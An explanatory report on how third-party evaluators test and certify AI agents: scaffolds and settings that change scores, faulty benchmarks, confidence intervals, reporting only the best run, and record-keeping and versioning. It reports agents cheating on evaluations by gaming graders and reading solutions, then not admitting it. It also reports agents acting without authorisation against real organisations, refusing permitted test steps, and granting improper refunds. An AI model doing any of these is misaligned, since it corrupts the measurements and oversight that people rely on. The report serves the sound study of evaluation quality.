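# Auditability and accountability standards for third-party evaluation and certification of AI agents

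## What does a third-party evaluator of AI agents do?

A third-party evaluator of AI agents is an organisation that tests or audits an AI system it neither built nor intends to buy, and reports the result to people who cannot easily check for themselves. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a June 2026 article from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors now ask for such evidence before they commit money, insurers weigh it when they decide on coverage, and procurement teams have begun to treat AI governance as a contractual matter (DSIT is the UK's science and technology ministry). Because these people rely on findings that someone else produced, it matters whether anyone can check the evaluator's work and who answers for it if it is wrong.

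### The thing under test

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes actions towards a goal over many steps. The software around the model, called the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, connects it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, keeps a memory of earlier steps, and returns the result of each action to the model so it can choose the next one.

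An evaluator needs to test an agent's whole configuration, which includes the model, scaffold, tools, permissions and settings. For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. The model reads the complaint, the scaffold lets it look up the order, and a permission setting allows it to pay out up to £50 without human approval. If the shop raises that limit to £5,000, or lets the agent read emails from strangers, the same model poses a different risk. An evaluator who only questioned the model in a chat window would miss both changes.

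The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that better scaffolding consistently improved results on its cybersecurity tests, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In mid-2026 the institute raised the cap on how much computing an agent could use during a test, which changed both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. Two evaluators using different scaffolding or computing limits could therefore test the same model honestly and publish different scores.

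Evaluation results also go out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes changes after release that may call for new testing, including new tools such as web search, extra training for a particular field, and a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). New agent software from outsiders can have the same effect even if the developer changes nothing.

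### How the work goes

The institute starts from a risk model, a specific path by which a capability could lead to harm, and designs tasks around it. Many of its agent tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. These are easy to score automatically because the agent either finds the text or does not. Before it gets access to a new model, the institute writes down and approves its methods, scoring rules and the general form of the report. Once it has access, it tunes prompts and tools to get the best performance it can from the model. It keeps the tasks used for tuning separate from the scored tasks, because overlap would inflate the score. It then compares the results with those of humans or other models.

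How thoroughly an evaluator tests an agent depends on the time available. As of 2024, the AI Security Institute was piloting three tiers of testing. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days to run, and the second adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. The third takes several weeks and includes full expert attacks on the system and sometimes trials with human participants. A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. The institute regarded how well the quicker tests predict the results of the longer ones as an open question.

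Evaluators also do work that involves little or no testing of their own. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, described three uses of outside assessors. An assessor may confirm the developer's own evaluation by rerunning it or reviewing its method and reasoning. It may examine the same safety claim using its own methods. It may also provide expertise that the developer's staff lack, for example in biosecurity. These uses support quite different conclusions, but a reader told only that "an outside firm assessed the agent" cannot tell which took place.

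### From a test to a certificate

Other industries settled most of the vocabulary long ago. The reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020) by ISO and IEC, which together write many of the world's technical standards. Most of what AI researchers call evaluation falls under "testing" in that standard.

| Activity | What it produces | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A measurement made by a set procedure | A laboratory pumps water into a pipe and records the pressure at which it bursts |
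| Audit | A judgement on how far something meets criteria fixed beforehand | An accountant compares a company's books with its invoices and the accounting rules |
| Attestation | A formal statement that something meets stated requirements | A kettle manufacturer signs a declaration that its kettle meets an electrical safety standard |
| Certification | An attestation by an outside body, usually for a set period | An independent body approves a bicycle helmet and lets the maker print its mark inside |
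| Accreditation | A formal finding that an evaluator or certifier is competent and impartial | A national body examines the laboratory that tests the helmets |

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, describes these activities as a sequence. A test or audit produces evidence, someone decides whether the evidence shows that the requirement is met, and only then does anyone issue a statement saying so. A test report alone is therefore not a certificate, even if the score is high. After the statement is issued, later checks, called surveillance, keep it valid.

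The certificate covers only what its standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot: if the aim is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is inadequate. Similarly, a certificate based on how politely the model declines harmful requests would leave the refund agent's power to move money untested. Certification is also not a warranty. *Attestation*, in the glossary of the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces the ISO/IEC wording that a statement of conformity does not "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". A buyer who wants someone to be liable has to rely on a contract or the law.

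### Who checks, and who pays

Any of these checks can be first-, second- or third-party, depending on who does it. The first party is the product's provider. The second party is someone with an interest in the product as a user, typically a buyer. The third party is a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. The matrix in StandardsPortal's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* shows that manufacturers and buyers may both test, but only third parties certify or accredit.

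The category depends on who controls the evaluation. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who runs an internal audit on a company's behalf and under its control is doing first-party work, even though the consultant belongs to another firm. By that test, some of what AI developers call third-party assessment is not third-party, particularly when outside experts assist a developer's own team. Government testers are also hard to classify. ISO/IEC place regulators and public purchasing bodies among those who represent users, which would make some government testing second-party. AI policy writing uses the term "third-party" more loosely, for any evaluator that neither built the system nor is buying it.

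Third-party evaluation of an AI agent involves four parties. The developer builds the agent, often on top of another company's model, in which case both companies may hold information the evaluator needs. The evaluator tests or audits the agent. The relying party, such as a customer, insurer or regulator, acts on the finding. The overseer holds the others to rules, and may be an accreditation body that examines evaluators or a public authority that checks developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes government bodies checking developers under California's law on advanced AI.

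In commercial work, the developer or the company deploying the agent usually pays for the evaluation. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats the audited firms as the evaluators' customers, and the Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Relying parties typically pay nothing and have no say in the evaluation's scope. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An evaluator with fully independent ownership can still have a conflict of interest that threatens its impartiality, because it may want a result that encourages the client to hire it again.

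Public funding removes that pressure, though the evaluator may still need the developer's goodwill. The UK institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that the institute regained access only after 17 days.

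### Auditability and accountability

How far people can rely on an evaluator's finding depends on whether it is auditable and accountable. A finding is auditable if another competent person can reconstruct how the evaluator reached it and test whether it holds. It is accountable if an identifiable party must explain it and faces consequences if it is wrong. The two properties are easy to confuse, but an evaluation service can have either without the other.

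Suppose an anonymous researcher tests the refund agent and posts the prompts, the exact model version, the scaffold code, a complete log of every run and the grading online. Any capable engineer can repeat the work and may well find a mistake in it, but a shop that relied on the result and lost money has nobody to hold responsible. Now suppose a well-known firm with professional insurance signs a one-page certificate for the same agent and deletes its logs a month later. The shop knows whom to sue, but it cannot establish whether the test ever included a refund above £50, and perhaps the firm cannot either. This kind of accountability is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to prove an error without the record.

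In practice, evaluators tend to be only partly accountable and auditable. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. The institute lists both this disclosure and the investigation of the causes that it later published. It publicly explained its own failure, and explanation is at least half of accountability. But the institute does not publish all its test results, because they often contain sensitive material, and outsiders cannot reconstruct confidential results.

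### The kinds of evaluator now at work

Government institutes are the most visible evaluators. A network of ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, completed its first best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which other national institutes and independent evaluators use. A shared format helps auditability because it makes a test easier for a second evaluator to repeat.

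Specialist testers work on narrower questions. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, a 2026 article from the transatlantic policy institute CEPA, names METR, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models can replicate themselves without human help, and Apollo Research, a London start-up that looks for deceptive behaviour. Such groups are few, and the Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that the field still had no accreditation for assessors and no settled way to fund them.

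Accounting and security-assessment firms have long experience of checking companies but less of measuring models. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, observed in *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that UK firms already sell third-party AI assurance, although it is still unsettled what good assurance looks like.

Standards companies write or apply the criteria. The British Standards Institution offers a service that tests algorithms and datasets using published technical standards, and a newer company publishes AIUC-1, a standard specifically for AI agents.

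The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. Third-party firms made up a relatively small part of it. The government also found that the quality of what they sell was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but in September 2025 none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, which left much of this market without an overseer.

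### Can an evaluation certify that an agent is safe?

On 24 October 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that the science was "too nascent" for independent evaluations to act as certification, by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. Its account of its own methods partly explains why. An agent that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, but a failure may be due to a real limit, a clumsy prompt, or a missing tool that a user could later supply. The institute did not claim to elicit anything close to the full capability of the systems it tested, and it warned against strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

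The AI Security Institute's later statements do not reverse this. In *Our First Year* (13 November 2024), Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer, said that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses the safety of a model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) set out the institute's plans to help establish best practice for advanced AI development that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said that the institute was not seeking to mandate requirements. Measurement also faces a new problem, as the institute reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations.

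This objection applies only to the claim that a system is safe. A certificate ordinarily means only that something meets a named standard, and the standard may cover matters an auditor can settle today, such as whether a company keeps proper records of its AI systems and has someone in charge of them. In 2025 the UK government judged the market too immature to get the full benefit from certifying assurance processes or accrediting assurance firms, and it left the certification of AI products out of scope. But it thought accredited certification of firms' management systems might be feasible in the near term. UKAS has been developing accreditation for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would go further and have UKAS approve assurance firms, though not the agents they evaluate, against requirements that the institute helps to write, a role that would take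 it beyond its present remit and need a political decision.

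## Why is a test score not enough without its record?

A test report on an AI agent usually leads with one score, such as the share of tasks the agent completed. The score often comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The evaluator decides how to run the agent, when to stop it and what to count as success. These decisions can change the score a great deal, but a reader who has only the score cannot see them.

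### Settings that change the score

Language models process text in tokens, each about the length of a short word, and evaluators limit how many a model may use. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two runs of the same model on the same mathematics test, with the same prompts and scoring. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per response, because the limit cut off almost every response before it reached an answer, and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024. Eight tokens is unrealistically low for a real test, but token limits also affect agents' results at much larger budgets. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites cybersecurity tests in which results improved by a steady amount each time the evaluators multiplied the token budget, up to 50 million tokens. If a report states that an agent failed to break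 into a system, the reader needs to know the agent's token budget.

An agent's score also depends on its scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. It ran some models both in a scaffold built for the task and in a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on fixing software bugs. The effect of a setting can be hard to predict. Letting models reason for longer failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Small omissions can also affect scores. According to Kirgis and colleagues, researchers at the AI lab Transluce raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard scaffold lacked.

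Scoring can go wrong even when the agent's work is good. Kirgis and colleagues mention a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was on a set of software tasks. On another benchmark, overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%.

Even the model's name does not fully identify what the evaluator tested. Many companies sell access to the same open model, and some compress it to save money. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services offering a model called gpt-oss-120B and found that accuracy on a competition mathematics test ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. (The paper's summary puts the widest gap at 12.5 points, which does not match these figures.) The six services that ran a compressed version averaged nine points below the 13 that ran the model at full precision.

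The software that runs the model can also affect its score. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, ran three models in five such programs on six benchmarks. Scores changed significantly for some models even with random sampling turned off, and the team notes that people who publish scores almost never name the software. This evidence comes mostly from single questions. In a long agent task, small differences at each step might add up or cancel out.

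Agent evaluators face the same uncertainty about what they are testing. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights, the numbers that define it, without notice and kept the same name. A buyer could then receive a different model from the one in the test report.

### Faults in the tests themselves

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 17 agent benchmarks that leading AI developers use or that won academic awards, and assessed ten of them against a checklist. The checklist covers whether an agent can solve each task if and only if it has the skill under test, and whether the grader passes the work if and only if the agent did the task. It also covers how openly the benchmark's makers report its limits. Seven benchmarks had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in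 reporting.

The team found in experiments that the faults could misstate an agent's performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

| Benchmark | What agents do in it | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | Serve simulated customers | Doing nothing counts as success when the request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer | Write software features | Agents can reach the material used for grading | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
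| KernelBench | Write code for graphics chips | The grader tries too narrow a range of inputs | Scores about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Use websites | Lenient answer matching and an unchecked AI grader | Scores 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| OSWorld (browser tasks) | Operate a web browser | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The do-nothing agent in the table scored higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's main models at the time. Some of the airline requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the right response is to leave the booking alone. The grader also passes an agent that returns an empty reply, because the booking stays unchanged.

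Kirgis and colleagues studied the same 50 airline tasks and found that half were faulty. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's written policy; in eight, the instructions were ambiguous; and in eight, there was a database or grading error. They scored each of 13 models by the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. On average, the models passed about 10.4 of the original 50 tasks and 10 of the remaining 25, so they had passed almost none of the faulty ones.

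This correction may be too large, because the team began its search with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so the tasks it removed were probably ones that pulled the average down. But it checked each fault by hand, and a separate team at Amazon had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were the same. Together with the findings of Zhu and colleagues, this means that one benchmark contained some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. A shop could not tell from the headline score whether its agent was better or worse than it looked.

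A score on the corrected tasks still leaves out things a buyer would want to know. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper credit, refund or upgrade. That difference probably matters more than the overall score to a shop whose agent can pay out money.

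### Passing without the skill, and failing with it

An agent with tools can find ways to cheat on a test on its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, searched its old test logs for this behaviour and published the results in November 2025. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the test implements it. Whether the agent broke an explicit rule does not matter here, because the measurement is wrong either way.

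In "solution contamination", the agent obtains information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. Solution contamination produced a successful result in 0.3% of logs on one cybersecurity benchmark and 0.1% on a coding benchmark. Grader gaming did so in 0.2% of logs on the coding benchmark and 4.8% on a second cybersecurity benchmark. All of these figures are lower bounds.

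Most of these rates are small, but the problem can be larger elsewhere. NIST cites work by the testing company Scale AI, which found that models' performance fell by about 15% once it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news outlet, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that all five models in its study, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had attempted to cheat. This is compatible with CAISI's results because CAISI counted successful cheating in past logs, while the UK institute looked for attempts.

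The UK study also found that models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. An evaluator therefore cannot rely on questioning the agent afterwards, and needs a record of the commands the agent ran and the files and websites it opened.

Such records also help evaluators check one another. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. According to NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the benchmark's documentation did not clearly state which setting to use, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading the others' posted logs. Until then, people could have compared the scores without knowing that the tests were different. When users later found a loophole in the benchmark, they could use its published logs to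 assess how much the loophole had affected earlier results.

A low score can also mislead by understating what an agent can do. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the UK institute, CAISI, METR and other groups, describes a test in which an agent attempted 40 hacking challenges ten times each and scored unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some of the logs, they found that the agent had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped partway through.

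They first read a sample of the logs, then searched all of them. A keyword search missed refusals that used other words, so they had an AI model read each log in full and sort it into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. They compared its labels with a researcher's on 400 samples and found 99% accuracy. Identifying refusals matters for safety because an agent that refuses a task in a test may still be able to do it, and may do it if someone rewords the request.

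Automated reading is less reliable when the question calls for more judgement. Kirgis and colleagues asked two AI models to pick out the faulty airline tasks, and compared their answers with the 25 that people had identified. GPT-5 found 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Claude's were false alarms. The team defends using AI readers to check an unreliable test despite these errors, because looking for one specific behaviour in a finished log is much easier than carrying out the original task. That seems right, provided that people check a sample of the results.

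### How much can one run establish?

Suppose an evaluator gives the refund agent 100 independent scenarios and it handles 83 correctly. Another 100 scenarios would probably give a slightly different result, so the agent's true success rate, the rate it would reach over a very large number of similar scenarios, may be higher or lower than 83%. A 95% confidence interval shows the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such tests.

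A common version, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.83), n is the number of scenarios (100), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.818 ± 0.073, or roughly 74% to 89%.

The agent appears to pass if the mark is 80%, though its true rate could easily be 76%, and appears to fail if the mark is 85%, though its true rate could be 87%. An evaluator who wants good evidence that the true rate is above 80% could require the lower end of the interval to exceed 80%. The agent would then need 88 successes in 100 scenarios, but 830 in 1,000 would be enough because the interval narrows to about 80.5–85%. A pass mark therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the number of scenarios and whether the mark applies to the observed score or to the lower end of the interval. The interval covers only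 chance, not errors caused by a faulty grader or an agent that cheats.

An agent's behavior also varies when the scenario stays the same. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and on 26 airline tasks that the Amazon team had not found faulty. They ran each task five times, with the randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed it. In separate runs, they reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced technical failures. They used twelve measures of consistency, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the harm done when it failed.

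One way to measure whether an agent gets the same outcome each time is to take its success rate p on each task, calculate (2p − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task, or in none, gets 1 for that task. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always completes the same four-fifths of the tasks is 80% accurate and has a consistency of 1. An agent that completes every task in four runs out of five is also 80% accurate, but its consistency is 0.36.

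Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in every model they tested. Overall reliability improved only slightly across 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Most agents coped well with technical failures, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. The study covers two benchmarks and uses one scaffold for each, so other agents may behave differently.

For a company deploying an agent, the pattern of failure matters as much as the rate. If the refund agent always fails on orders with two delivery addresses, the shop can send those orders to a person, but if the failures are unpredictable, it can't tell which orders to send. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a submission by Princeton researchers, makes a similar point and recommends that evaluators not present a single run as proof of reliable capability. To tell consistent failures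 from unpredictable ones, the company needs the result of each scenario in each run.

### Reporting the best of ten runs

Repeated runs give better evidence if the evaluator reports all of them, but they also make it easier to mislead. Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 90% takes a test of 100 independent scenarios with a pass mark of 95. It is below the required standard and should fail.

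The chance of exactly k successes in one run is C(100, k) × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k scenarios from 100. This gives 3.39% for 95 successes, 1.59% for 96, 0.59% for 97, 0.16% for 98, 0.03% for 99 and less than 0.01% for 100. The chance of passing is the sum of these, about 5.8%.

Suppose the evaluator makes ten independent runs and reports only the best. Each run fails with probability 0.942, so all ten fail with probability 0.942¹⁰, or about 0.55. The chance that at least one passes is about 45%. With twelve runs, it rises to about 51%.

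The calculation assumes that results vary from run to run. If an agent always failed the same ten scenarios, it would score 90 every time and the evaluator would gain nothing by repeating the test. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency, which suggests that real agents vary a good deal. An evaluator could also draw new scenarios for each run, or might try ten prompts or ten token budgets and sincerely believe that the best result came from the "right" settings.

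There is evidence of something similar on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined two million comparisons and 243 models, and found that an unstated policy let certain companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

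To see how much this could help, the team submitted two identical copies of one of its own models. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies was within the leaderboard's margin of error, and a company can benefit from such chance differences by choosing its highest score. The likely size of the benefit is less clear, because the paper gives the gain in a simulation as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

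Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not establish how much Meta gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses. Neither limitation changes the fact that if scores vary by chance, the highest of several will on average be higher than a typical one. The team accepts that developers have good reasons to test unreleased models privately, but recommends that the leaderboard publish every result, forbid companies from withdrawing scores, and limit each company to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time.

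To tell whether an evaluator ran a test several times and reported only the best result, a reader would need a list of every run it started, including those it abandoned, with the time, settings and score of each. A complete log of the best run would not be enough, because everything in it would be true. The evaluator would also have to file a plan before testing, stating the number of runs and how it would combine them. It would have to keep the list in a form that reveals later deletions. An auditor could then compare the list with the model provider's usage and billing records. If the evaluator reported one run but the provider charged for ten, the evaluator would have to explain the other nine.

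## What must an evaluator record, and how are versions tracked?

A list of every run lets a reader check whether a reported result is the best of several runs. To reconstruct the whole test, a second evaluator also needs other records, including the plan, the exact agent, the test version, the settings and the grading. Two official documents, both voluntary, set out most of these records.

The American one is NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests. CAISI released it as a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers AI agent systems as well as language models. It appears to be the latest version still, since NIST showed no final text among the centre's announcements in early December 2026. The final version may carry a different number. The centre's November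 draft on how far AI helps people carry out tasks, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced, belongs to a new series as SP 2400-801. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

The other document is *Best Practice*, the July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten government bodies. It builds on the NIST draft and addresses third-party evaluators directly.

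### From the test plan to the report

The Network asks evaluators to write down, before any testing, why they are testing and to define exactly what they intend to measure, including what they leave out. For example, "handles refunds well" is too vague to score, but a grader can check whether an agent "pays the refund that the shop's written policy allows, and nothing else." An evaluator who uses an existing benchmark also notes what the benchmark claims to measure, how accurate that claim is, and how it relates to the purpose of the test.

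The plan then sets out the evaluation protocol, which specifies the tasks, the wording of the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its output. The Network says every model in a comparison should face the same scoring rules and graders, or the scores may reflect differences in grading. It allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model may hold back another. The evaluator has to record what it kept constant.

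Evaluators need to experiment to find a good prompt, but the Network counts tuning on the scored tasks among the most common and serious mistakes. It suggests dividing the tasks into three sets with no overlap. The evaluator explores the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, adjusts prompts and settings on another 70–80%, and uses the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. These percentages are a rule of thumb, since the number of tasks in the tuning set matters more than its share. The evaluator records how it divided the tasks and why. It also lists the configurations it tried and discarded, with the reason for each change and its effect on results, so readers can judge whether the final setup was a fair test.

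The Network wants evaluators to record the model version, the provider, and how the provider serves the model, including how much text the model accepts and any compression. It also wants them to record the sampling settings (which control how random the output is), the amount of reasoning, and whether the developer's safeguards were on. If evaluators tried to get around the safeguards, they should record how they tried and what happened. Even with the randomness set to zero, they still need repeated runs, because the way a provider groups requests can change the output.

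The rule for combining repeated attempts matters as much as any setting, because it can greatly change the same agent's score. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, and the evaluator runs it three times. Averaging the attempts gives an expected score of 60%. Counting the task as solved if at least two attempts succeed gives 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure known as pass@3, gives 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Requiring all three to succeed gives 0.6³, or about 22%.

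During the test, the evaluator keeps task logs and judge logs. Task logs contain everything the model received and produced, including responses from its tools and environment. Judge logs contain the same information for any AI model that graded the work, so a reader can check whether a low score reflects a poor answer or a grading error. The evaluator stores both with the commit hash of the test code, a string that identifies the exact version used. The Network warns that without such details, the logs may be impossible to interpret or reproduce later.

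The evaluator also labels each run as a debugging, development or final run. The Network recommends starting with small runs to catch faults and alternating them with larger ones until the setup works, so even an honest evaluator will have many runs that don't appear in the report. The labels help an auditor distinguish these from a final run that the evaluator left out because the score was disappointing. This works only if the evaluator applies the label before seeing the score, which the guidance doesn't mention.

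Inspect Evals is a library of more than 200 tests that run on the UK institute's Inspect software. Its guide, *Best Practices for Evaluations*, also recommends recording details that are easy to lose, including the prompt version, the reason each run ended, and the seed that fixes any random choices. Evaluators should also tie a test to one exact version of any dataset it downloads, because the owner may change the data later. If an AI judge compares systems, the guide suggests starting with 50 to 100 grades from people or a stronger judge, since ordinary error bars do not show whether a judge is applying the wrong standards.

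The NIST draft's practices for the report itself cover statistics, sharing details and data, and qualifying claims. According to *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft suggests that evaluators consider reporting results for individual tasks as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. How much an evaluator should publish is a separate question from what it should keep. All this work costs money, and the Network does not settle which items a small evaluator should prioritize.

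### What the guidance leaves open for agents

The Network excluded tests of AI agents from its document, along with attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. It notes that many of the document's practices also apply to agents, but agents raise further questions about reliability, scaffold design and the setup of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent acts during a test. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol from METR, and the work of Rabanser and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues for these questions.

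These exclusions cover most of what the shop with the refund agent wants to know. The July guidance gives an evaluator no agreed way to record the agent's tools and permissions, the contents of its memory at the start of a run, the state of the database it acts on, or the version of any AI model that plays the customer. Two evaluators could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still keep records that can't be compared.

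The NIST draft covers agents, but the *Comment* from Princeton researchers identifies gaps. The draft presents the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the *Comment* calls for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. The *Comment* also recommends that evaluators ask the agent how confident it is and compare the answer with what happened, a step it says is missing from the draft. In August 2026 NIST announced TEVV-Athlon, a broader evaluation framework that includes agentic systems, though organisations have to adapt it to their own applications.

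### How to number a changed test

Tests change over time, as agents do. Test makers fix bugs, replace faulty tasks and extend time limits, so a score from last year's version may not be comparable with one from this year's. The Network recommends a consistent version-numbering scheme, such as semantic versioning, a software convention that uses three-part numbers like 2.3.1. The major version (2) increases with a significant change to the test's design, the minor version (3) with additions or adjustments, and the patch number (1) with bug fixes.

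A patch that fixes a bug can change scores more than a redesign does. For example, fixing the scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse would count as a patch.

Inspect Evals stopped using three-part version numbers for individual tests on 18 February 2026, according to its *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*. *Task Versioning* describes the replacement, a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up whenever a change could make results for the same model non-comparable, which can include a new dataset or even a small scoring fix. The letter changes when users have to start the test differently.

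| Change to a refund test | Semantic version | Number and letter | Are old and new scores comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace single complaints with full conversations | 1.4.2 becomes 2.0.0 | 1-A becomes 2-A | No |
| Add 50 scenarios about damaged goods | 1.4.2 becomes 1.5.0 | 1-A becomes 2-A | Only on the original scenarios |
| Fix a grader that rejected correct refunds | 1.4.2 becomes 1.4.3 | 1-A becomes 2-A | Only if the evaluator regrades the old logs |
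| Rename a setting that users type in | 1.4.2 becomes 1.5.0 | 1-A becomes 1-B | Yes |

The library as a whole still uses three-part version numbers, and Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* lists scorer fixes as patches. An evaluator that records only the library's version could miss a change in scoring, so it should also record the version of the individual test.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses invented scores on MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, to illustrate the problem. GPT-4o produces a valid entry in 90.9% of tasks under version 3-A, and GPT-5 in 95.5% under version 4-B. Between the two versions, the maintainers raised a time limit to six minutes, which could explain some or all of the gain. The evaluator can rerun the old model on the new test, where GPT-4o scores 92.0%, or run the new model on the old test, where GPT-5 scores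 94.0%. The gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 3.5 or 3.1, well within the example's margin of error. Both methods cost money, and using the old test also brings back any faults that the new one corrected.

### When does a changed agent become a different agent?

Assigning version numbers is harder for agents than for tests because an agent's parts have different owners. The shop writes the prompt and sets the permissions, a software company may supply the scaffold, and a model provider can change the model without telling either of them. Neither the Network's document nor the public account of the NIST draft contains a rule for when such changes make a tested agent count as a new one.

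An agent whose configuration differs in any way from the one in the report is not the agent the evaluator tested, and it should get a new configuration number. Old findings may still hold, but that is a matter of judgement for each finding. After each change, the evaluator could state which findings it carries over, which it will retest and which it withdraws.

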